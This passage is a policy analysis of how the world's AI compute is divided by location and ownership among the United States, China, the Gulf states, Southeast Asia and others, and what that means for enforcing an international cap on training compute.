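Only the United States government could enforce a training cap on most of the world's AI compute under its own territorial law. If every other country joined a treaty, the parties would have only about 28% of the world's AI compute by location. They would have about 26% by ownership, because the five companies and xAI owned roughly 74% at the end of 2025. The treaty would leave out 28 to 37 million H100e at the end of 2026.

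Errors in the estimates are unlikely to change this conclusion. Some chips recorded as arriving in the United States may have been smuggled out again. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling to China is 1.6 million H100e through 2025. If customs records had wrongly counted all of these chips as American, the true US share at the end of 2025 would have been about 60% instead of 69%. A treaty without the United States could cover a majority only if Epoch AI had overestimated the US share by about 20 percentage points. The estimates for owners and for location rely on different evidence, and both would have to be badly wrong in the same direction for the conclusion to change.

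Concentrated ownership would make American rules easier to apply. A law that bound six companies would cover nearly three quarters of the world's compute, including what they own abroad. The remaining American chips belong to a larger number of smaller companies, which would be harder to regulate.

Inspectors would probably start in the states with the most data centers. Of the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, 15 were in Texas, 7 each in Ohio and Virginia, and 4 each in Nebraska and Iowa. Some of these are still under construction.

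The same concentration would make other parties depend on American compliance. If the United States withdrew, the treaty would lose most of its coverage at once, and American developers could use far more chips than anyone else to exceed the cap. The draft from Scher and colleagues allows 10²⁴ FLOP, which Colossus 2 alone could perform in about eleven minutes if it ran as efficiently as the sixteen H100s in the earlier example. China and other parties would therefore have good reason to demand inspections at American sites before they limited their own training.

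If the United States acted alone instead, 11 to 15 million H100e would still be outside its territory at the end of 2026, seven to ten times the capacity of Colossus 2. American companies own some of that compute, so the US government could regulate it through them.

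## How much AI compute does China have, at home and abroad?

China probably had about 1.9 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025, roughly 9% of the world total. Chinese companies may have rented another million or so abroad, but that figure is much less certain. Published estimates of China's share range from just over 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things.

### Why the published shares differ

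The lowest figure, just over 5%, comes from Epoch AI's count of chip owners at the end of 2025, which leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The customs-based estimate of about 10% covers chips that ended up in China between 2022 and mid-2026, whoever bought them. It probably includes some smuggled chips, such as those that appear in Chinese customs records as servers from Malaysia.

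Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts China's share of AI compute at 11–11.5%, measured in gigawatts of electrical power. In the Epoch AI ownership data it draws on, China has about 5% of the H100e. The power-based share is higher because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. That measure is useful to energy planners, who are part of the forecast's intended audience, but a training cap limits computation, so for a treaty it overstates China's share about twofold.

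The highest figure, 15%, is China's share of the clusters that Epoch AI could find in March 2025, a sample that missed most of the world's compute. The share also varies between analyses of Epoch AI's data. *Compute Power by Geography*, an anonymous web page from Visuals for Humans, put it at 10.8%, based on 482 clusters with known locations.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
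| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Chips bought legally or made in China, in H100e | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, customs | 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips that ended up in China, in H100e | About 10% |
| The same customs data | 2022 to mid-2026 | The same chips, by number | 18% |
| Europe 2031 | Early 2026 | The owners' data, in gigawatts | 11–11.5% |
| Epoch AI, clusters | March 2025 | Known clusters in China, by 16-bit speed | 15% |
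| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Legal, domestic, smuggled and rented chips, in H100e | 14% |

The last row is ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e divided by a world total of 20 million. The result is close to the cluster figure only by coincidence, because the cluster list leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Legal imports

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Each time, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that complied. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's sales data to estimate how many of each model China bought.

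| Chip | Period of legal sales | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Until October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | | About 2 million | About 460,000 |

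ChinaTalk is 90% confident that the total is between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e. It trusts this part of its estimate most, because the sellers are public companies and most of the chips were made only for China. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide.

The H20 made up three quarters of these chips but less than half of their computing power, which helps explain why China has a much larger share of the world's chips than of its compute. But the H20 has unusually fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal imports would equal about 1.7 million H100e for inference instead of 460,000.

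### What became of the H200 licenses

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much stronger chip that counts as about one H100e. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule allowing case-by-case approval of the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

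Companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by almost half.

Few of the AI chips that the US approved for China were shipped. The licensing records, which a committee of the House of Representatives released in November 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). About ten Chinese companies had clearance by May but had received no chips, and in July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*).

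Sales then rose for one quarter. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October, then halted all shipments, including licensed ones. At $25,000 to $31,000 a chip, that would buy 77,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number approved. These chips are too recent to be included in any estimate in the table of shares.

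### Chips made in China

China had made or legally bought 1.2 million H100e of chips by the end of 2025. Subtracting ChinaTalk's figure of 460,000 H100e for imports leaves about 740,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips.

Huawei's output gives a similar number. You and colleagues attribute roughly 800,000 Ascend chips to Huawei in 2025, which would amount to about 640,000 H100e if all were the newer 910C. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 of the older 910B in 2024, which adds about 75,000 H100e. The sum of 715,000 H100e is probably a little high, because some of the 2025 chips were also 910Bs.

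The quality of this compute is harder to judge. Huawei's 910C is rated at about 0.8 H100e, but it achieved about 60% of an H100's performance in tests by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. Huawei's software is also newer and less stable than Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware for more than 90% of the 130 language models in their 2017–2024 data. ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for inference.

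That division of labor may not last. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend 950, and will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips.

### Horinger and Ulanqab

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100e, its IT power at 170 megawatts, and its capital cost at $6.4 billion.

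Researchers tracked the construction on satellite images. They counted a building as operational when it looked structurally complete and its cooling fans appeared to be turning, and they reduced each building's planned capacity to about 76% to match the reported share of racks in use. They estimate the site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. A fourth building should bring it to 104,000 around the end of 2026, and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028.

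In early November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Using the higher estimate for Colossus 2 from later that month, the share is 5.5%. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. This 2.5-fold difference is close to the gap between China's share measured in H100e and its share measured in gigawatts.

If there were 2.5 to 3 million H100e in China in mid-2026, Horinger held about 3% of them. The rest must be spread over many other sites, some of which may be larger than Horinger. Public information on Chinese construction plans is so limited that the Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of clusters planned up to 2030.

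DeepSeek reportedly plans a much larger site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with about one gigawatt of power and Huawei chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, gives late 2027 or early 2028 as the earliest date for partial operation. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, and no chip count or signed contract is public. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, one gigawatt would support 320,000 to 480,000 H100e, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling and other equipment. Even the upper figure is only about a third of Colossus 2's current compute.

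### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI based its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e partly on indictments and press investigations, which account for about 157,000 missing or diverted chips (282,000 H100e). Prosecutors have not proved most of these allegations in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But authorities and journalists have surely missed some smuggling.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. One starts from the 282,000 H100e in known smuggling cases, discounts allegations that may be false or overstated, and scales up for undetected cases. Epoch AI assumes that 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is about 530,000 H100e. Without the discounts, dividing 282,000 by 25% would give more than 1.1 million.

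The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. It then adds the chips that Epoch AI expects to bypass these sellers, about 18% of the total. The median is 700,000 H100e. The upper end of the range is 2.3 million, because the number of sellers and the sales per seller could both be high.

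Epoch AI gives more weight to the estimate from known cases, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the other, higher estimate. This is because Epoch AI averaged two distributions that both have a long tail of very high values, which pull the average up.

| Period | Earlier estimates in H100e (90% range) | Epoch AI in H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
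| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The earlier estimate for 2024 comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and the other two come from ChinaTalk. The total for both years exceeds the sum of the rows above it because ChinaTalk counted every chip in the 2024 estimate as a full H100e, while Epoch AI assumes in its comparison that about a third were weaker A100s. Epoch AI's total compute is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent, powerful models. Its chip count is only 23% higher.

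The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used the same approach for 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model in its seller-based estimate.

Trade data provide a check that does not depend on indictments or journalists. Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade in 2024 and 2025 differ by about $3.2 billion. In the cases that Epoch AI collected, an H100e cost roughly $15,000 to $25,000 before any black-market premium, so the missing servers could hold 130,000 to 210,000 H100e. This one route would account for a fifth to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate. But some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, and honest errors in customs forms could explain part of the gap.

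The November 2026 news was mostly about a case Epoch AI had already counted. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the difference as 111,000 H100e, or 39% of the compute in its known cases. If Megaspeed could account for those chips, the estimate from known cases would fall considerably.

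The US Commerce and Justice departments are criminally investigating the company, and Singapore is investigating it for false declarations, according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Gulf News' *Nvidia scandal* reports that in early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He did not say how many. Nvidia has said it will require some AI data centers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. If Nvidia publishes or shares the results, estimates of smuggling could become much more precise.

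### The total, from supply and from demand

These parts are enough to add up the compute inside China at the end of 2025 and to estimate how much Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Part | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | ChinaTalk, from sales data |
| Chinese-made chips | 740,000 | Epoch AI's figure for legal and domestic chips, minus legal imports |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Epoch AI's median |
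| Total inside China | 1.86 million | Sum of the above |
| Rented abroad | About 1.15 million | What remains of ChinaTalk's total |
| Total in Chinese use | About 3 million | Sum |

The total inside China would be 1.5 million H100e (7% of the world's compute) with Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling, or 2.8 million (14%) with its high estimate.

ChinaTalk estimates all compute in Chinese use at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is below the table's 3 million only because its figure for smuggled chips is lower. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the piece, attributes the wide range mainly to smuggling and remote access.

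His colleague Nick Corvino made the estimate from demand. ChinaTalk describes the calculation:

1. Running AI models for all their users in China, and for foreign users of Chinese services, would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest item, 50,000 H100e, is for businesses that connect their software to AI models. About 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e between them.
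2. Chips in use for inference are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50% for probable underreporting, and estimated how many such runs Chinese developers carry out. Each training chip works about 2,336 hours a year, which implies 128,000 H100e.
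4. Inference and training together need about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all Chinese AI chips are operating at any moment, because others are in reserve, in transit or between jobs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the result by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and common estimates. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. What the 20% measures matters just as much. If it is the share of chips doing useful work at a given moment, it should be applied to the yearly average of chips in use, which is 237,000 H100e for inference plus about 34,000 for training. China's total would then be about 1.4 million H100e.

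The demand estimate therefore supports the supply estimate only weakly. It makes a total of 10 million H100e unlikely, but it is too rough to distinguish 2 million from 4 million. Corvino acknowledges that both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Estimates of China's compute for 2026 also disagree. The world had about 32 million H100e in June 2026, so China's 10% share in the customs data would be about 3.2 million. Adding up the separate sources of China's compute is unlikely to give more than 2.4 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which would have added roughly 300,000 H100e in the first half of the year, and smuggling at the 2025 rate would have added 240,000. The customs data may include smuggled chips that Epoch AI's model misses, or chips from smaller Chinese designers, which the ownership count leaves out. Banyan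 Hill's *Chart of the Week* also puts China's customs share slightly below 10%, which would narrow the gap a little. Extending both estimates to the end of 2026 gives a range of about 3 to 5 million H100e inside China.

### Compute rented abroad

Nobody has published a direct count of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS gave no figure when it moved to restrict the practice in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes. The table's 1.15 million H100e is what remains after subtracting the other parts from the total, so errors in any of the other figures affect it. It would be close to zero with ChinaTalk's lowest total and about 3 million with its highest.

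The central figure for the compute Chinese companies rent abroad is large but possible. About 4.4 million H100e were outside both the United States and China at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies rented only there, they were using about a quarter of it.

One provider, Megaspeed, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Nvidia found 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. If these were the same mix of models as the missing chips, they would amount to about 190,000 H100e, though Megaspeed may not have rented all of them to Chinese customers. A White House adviser has said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

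US export controls mostly permitted such rentals until November 2026. A new rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed if a data center later starts serving such customers. Existing providers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, including subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. Data centers may still run commercial recommendation systems for Chinese companies without a license if they file a notice.

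The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s at one data center or a group of linked ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the efficiency of the example in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 750 H100s would reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days, so a Chinese company could exceed the cap without needing a license under the American rule. A separate provision, described in Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), requires a license when someone else uses the remote compute to train models for Chinese companies.

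American law applies to these data centers because of where their chips come from, regardless of the data centers' location or owner. In practice, the United States depends on pressure, such as refusing to supply more chips, and on the cooperation of host countries to enforce it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to evade those controls. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help Malaysian officials start a register.

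Chinese law can reach Chinese companies that rent compute abroad, but not the data centers that supply it. This rented compute may be close to two fifths of all the compute that Chinese companies use, and American suppliers could cut off much of it if the United States joined a treaty and China did not. Gulf News reports that the November rule has already largely cut off Chinese developers' access to newer and more powerful chips, but existing providers still have until February to apply for licenses.

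If a treaty's share of the world's compute is calculated by where chips are located, China's figure is the 1.9 million H100e inside the country at the end of 2025, excluding chips rented abroad.

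## How much AI compute do the Gulf states and other countries have?

About 18% of the AI compute supplied between 2022 and mid-2026 went to countries other than the United States and China. The world had about 32 million H100e in June 2026, so these countries had about 5.8 million. The Gulf states have only a small part of that, but one campus planned in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold 4 to 6 million.

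### How the 18% divides

The headline results of Epoch AI's customs study give separate shares only for the United States and China, but other evidence gives a rough idea of how the rest is split among other countries.

The European Union probably has the largest share of the compute outside the United States and China. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* reports that the EU had under 5% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of known clusters. All countries outside the United States and China together had about 10%, so the EU had up to half of their compute. If the EU also has up to half of the 18% in the customs data, it has at most about 2.9 million H100e. This estimate is weak because the list missed most of the world's clusters.

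Southeast Asia probably has the next most AI compute. In October 2026, IFP estimated that data centers abroad would supply about 24% of China's total compute by the end of the year, and that three quarters of that capacity would be in Southeast Asia (UA.News, *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*). If China has 3 to 5 million H100e at home by then, its companies would be renting 0.7 to 1.2 million in Southeast Asia. The region's total must be higher, since its data centers also have other customers.

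American companies own some of the chips in these countries, so American company law can reach part of the 18% as well.

### Operating, under construction and announced in the Gulf

Most data centers in the Gulf were built for ordinary cloud services. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Gulf Data Center Association, a trade body, which counted about 1 gigawatt of capacity at the end of 2024. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had about 40% each and Qatar 10%. The count includes sites still under construction, so the table's figures for operating capacity are upper limits.

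| Country | Operating at the end of 2024 (data centers of all kinds) | Under construction in late 2026 | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 400 MW | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 800 MW more for Stargate UAE, 4 GW for the rest of the campus |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 400 MW | Part of the Middle East's 2.2 GW | Up to 500 MW for Humain with Nvidia chips |
| Qatar | Up to 100 MW | Part of the Middle East's 2.2 GW | A state AI infrastructure company, Qai, founded in December 2025 |

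Far more capacity is planned across the region than is operating. According to figures from the property company JLL, cited in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), the whole Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt operating, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 gigawatts in planning.

The largest project is the Abu Dhabi campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned capacity as 5 gigawatts, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium building the campus with American partners. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reported in October 2026 that they were almost finished. It also quotes an executive of a state-owned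 AI company who said that work "never stopped" during the war, though the executive has an interest in saying so.

At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, 200 megawatts would support 160,000 to 240,000 H100e, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling and other equipment. That is about 0.5–0.7% of the world's compute in June 2026. The whole 5-gigawatt campus would support 4 to 6 million H100e, at most about a quarter of the 23 million that TRG's ranking already assigns to the Emirates. Power supply could be a constraint. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

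Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, the national AI company, in May 2025, and Humain later merged with the AI arm of the state oil company, Aramco. At the launch, Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of AI data centers over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The United States has so far approved only a fraction of the several hundred thousand chips.

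### Who will own and use the chips

American companies will use much of the compute in the UAE. The partners said in May 2025 that G42 would build Stargate UAE and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also involved. Alexander expects the rest of the campus to be data centers with separate owners and operators, led by G42 and American companies. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is deliberately making itself part of America's global compute network, to serve regions that data centers in the United States cannot easily reach.

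Stargate UAE would therefore count as the UAE's compute by location, but mostly as the United States' by use. If the United States joined a treaty and the UAE did not, American law could still forbid OpenAI and Oracle to train models there that are larger than the treaty allows. It could not bind G42 in the same way, and G42 and its affiliates own much of the UAE's infrastructure. Khazna, which belongs to G42 and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX, operates most of the country's data centers.

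Gulf investors also own compute, or the buildings that house it, in the United States. Core42, a G42 company, is expanding its site at Lake Mariner from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. In October 2025, MGX and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund were part of a group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with 5 gigawatts of capacity, about five times the operating capacity of the Middle East. Other companies' chips may fill those buildings. The buildings are all under American law, so a treaty that counted chips by location would assign the chips in them to the United States.

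### The American export approvals

The US government decides how many advanced chips reach the Gulf. In late 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit speed, so each company could buy up to about 87,500 H100e. The two approvals together equaled less than 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

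Microsoft's approvals were smaller. The company said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE and licenses to ship another 60,400. An A100 is worth about 0.31 H100e, so the total would be roughly 26,000 H100e.

In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) loosened its export rules for the UAE by moving it out of two restricted groups and into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a license, but state-owned companies cannot. EnterpriseAM reports that eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI, also need no license for their projects there. BIS promised only to look favorably on license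 applications for MGX.

G42 and Core42 can also buy chips without a license, but Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* says this status expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice. Skadden gives the deadline as 10 April and explains that the two companies must become American companies by then to keep the status. The rule does not say what makes a company American. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean an American headquarters, an American parent or a change of shareholders. She expects the ambiguity to last as long as the United States sees a commercial interest and no evidence of risk.

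Saudi Arabia's access is less secure than the UAE's. Humain holds a license that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park warns that it "may be ephemeral." She attributes the difference partly to defense ties. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, and Saudi Arabia has a lower status. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling, and it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement. Both countries' ties to China worry members of Congress. G42 has sold its Huawei holdings, while Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

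These controls still apply when a Chinese company buys chips through a Gulf subsidiary. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license even if it takes delivery in the UAE, Singapore or Malaysia.

These conditions give Washington strong influence over future supplies. It can let G42's status lapse, revoke Humain's license or require more inspections for renewal. If the United States joined a treaty, it could demand that Gulf buyers register their clusters and comply with the cap, even if their governments had not signed. Like any control on sales, this pressure would be weaker for chips already installed. It would also be weaker if the Gulf states found another supplier, but EnterpriseAM notes that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training and that AMD and Qualcomm need the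 same American approvals.

American policy could also change for domestic reasons. An Abu Dhabi investor bought a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. Soliman does not expect a complete reversal even under a Democratic House, because American cloud companies are already heavily committed to the region.

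### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against American-run data centers in the Gulf. In March, strikes on two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE damaged two of the company's data center zones there. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also said it had struck an Amazon site in Bahrain, claiming that it supplied intelligence to the American military. In September, AWS said it could not restore data and services that customers had kept in only one of its zones in the UAE.

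The damage was mostly to cloud services, but it has changed the plans for AI compute. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Other accounts from October still describe a 5-gigawatt campus with work under way, so it is unclear how much of the plan has changed. Spreading the compute across more sites would make a very large training run harder, but it would also mean more places for treaty inspectors to find and visit.

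Security consultants say that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5–20 million per site and that advanced security can account for up to 5% of construction costs. Alexander estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $10–20 billion or more, so security alone is unlikely to stop a project that already has financing.

The effect on finance is less clear. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail global compute growth, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Before the war, the International Monetary Fund had forecast five-year budget surpluses for most Gulf states, including $158 billion for the UAE. Alexander expects the IMF to revise these forecasts, but says higher oil prices could leave some Gulf governments better off.

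Alexander's paper for Rice University's Baker Institute makes the main case that the Gulf will keep its advantages. The advantages he lists include cheap electricity, leaders who can decide quickly, and sovereign wealth funds with more than $5 trillion in financial assets. He argues that few other governments have money to spare for AI, and that the Gulf economies have unusually strong reasons to adopt it because they rely on low-skilled foreign labor. He finished the first draft in late February, just before the war began, and later added a section on it. He still expects the region to remain prominent.

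His argument is stronger for Gulf investment than for data centers in the Gulf. The funds can invest anywhere, and Core42 was already expanding in the United States after the strikes. A data center in the Gulf benefits from cheap power only if it survives the war. Soliman sees no reason for the war to stop construction and points out that Ukraine has kept building under Russian attack. But a global company such as Amazon can move its customers' work to another country when one site fails, as Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM, while a Gulf government that runs its own data center often cannot.

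The war may even have improved the UAE's access to chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that BIS cited the country's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for the July rule. So far the war has damaged cloud sites and forced a redesign of the largest project, but there is little evidence that it has reduced the number of AI chips going to the Gulf.

### Malaysia and its neighbors

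Malaysia has about 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity, more than the whole Middle East. People in the industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Some of the capacity runs ordinary cloud services, so the 1.4 gigawatts cannot be converted directly into H100e.

American companies are also large investors along the Strait of Malacca. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips dos EUA* (2026) reports investments of $6 billion each by Amazon and Oracle and $2 billion each by Microsoft and Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced another $15 billion in November 2026.

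New American export rules may increase American companies' share of data center ownership abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would require licenses for exports of high-performance chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and that data centers would have to check their customers more strictly, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb China's access* (2026). Companies based in the United States can still get chips without a license if they file monthly reports, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. If American cloud companies keep building while local operators wait for licenses, a growing share of these countries' compute will be within reach of American company law.

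Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips or oblige data centers to name their end users. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to export American AI chips. But a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai after its manufacturer, Gigabyte, delivered it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) also reports that the Malaysian government concedes it has no specific law against physical re-export. In late November, Malaysian officials told data center operators with advanced chips to follow the American rules, and Nvidia reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

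A treaty that Malaysia joined would therefore need new domestic law as well as a signature.

### Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia

European countries have many AI clusters but few very large ones. Alexander writes that planning rules and limited energy hold back data center construction in Europe. Germany's JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, equivalent to roughly 24,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 60 times as much compute.

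Britain, Germany and Japan have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, but they have only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters. Microsoft announced in September 2025 that it would build a cluster of more than 23,000 advanced Nvidia chips at Loughton, near London. That would be about 58,000 H100e if all the chips were GB300s. Britain's largest public system, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips. Japan's public ABCI 3.0 system is similar in size, with 6,128 Nvidia H200s.

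South Korea has larger plans. Nvidia said in October 2025 that the country's government and leading companies, including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, would deploy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. If all were Blackwell chips at 2.5 H100e each, they would total about 650,000 H100e, or 2% of the world's compute in June 2026. The companies did not promise to install them all at once.

India's government had assembled a pool of about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025, which researchers and startups can rent at a subsidized price. The chips are of several types, so their H100e total is uncertain. Google has promised to spend $15 billion over five years on a much bigger site, a data center hub of about a gigawatt in Visakhapatnam. If Google builds and fills it, the chips will be in India but belong to an American company.

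Russia probably has very little AI compute. The United States puts it in the same export control group as China, Iran and North Korea, so companies cannot legally sell it advanced American chips. The fastest Russian system in the 2021 world supercomputer ranking, Yandex's Chervonenkis, had 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 500 H100e. Smuggling has surely added to Russia's total, but the country would need hundreds of systems the size of Chervonenkis to match one large American site.

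Most other countries have no large AI clusters. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* describes a 2025 University of Oxford study that found data centers able to train or run AI models in only 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had the kind of chips needed to train advanced models. A treaty's coverage therefore depends on the participation of a small number of states.

### Countries that make chips but hold few of them

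Several countries with little AI compute have great influence over the supply of new chips:

- Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has 70% of the world market for semiconductor manufacturing, according to an estimate by the credit insurer Allianz Trade that Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* reports.
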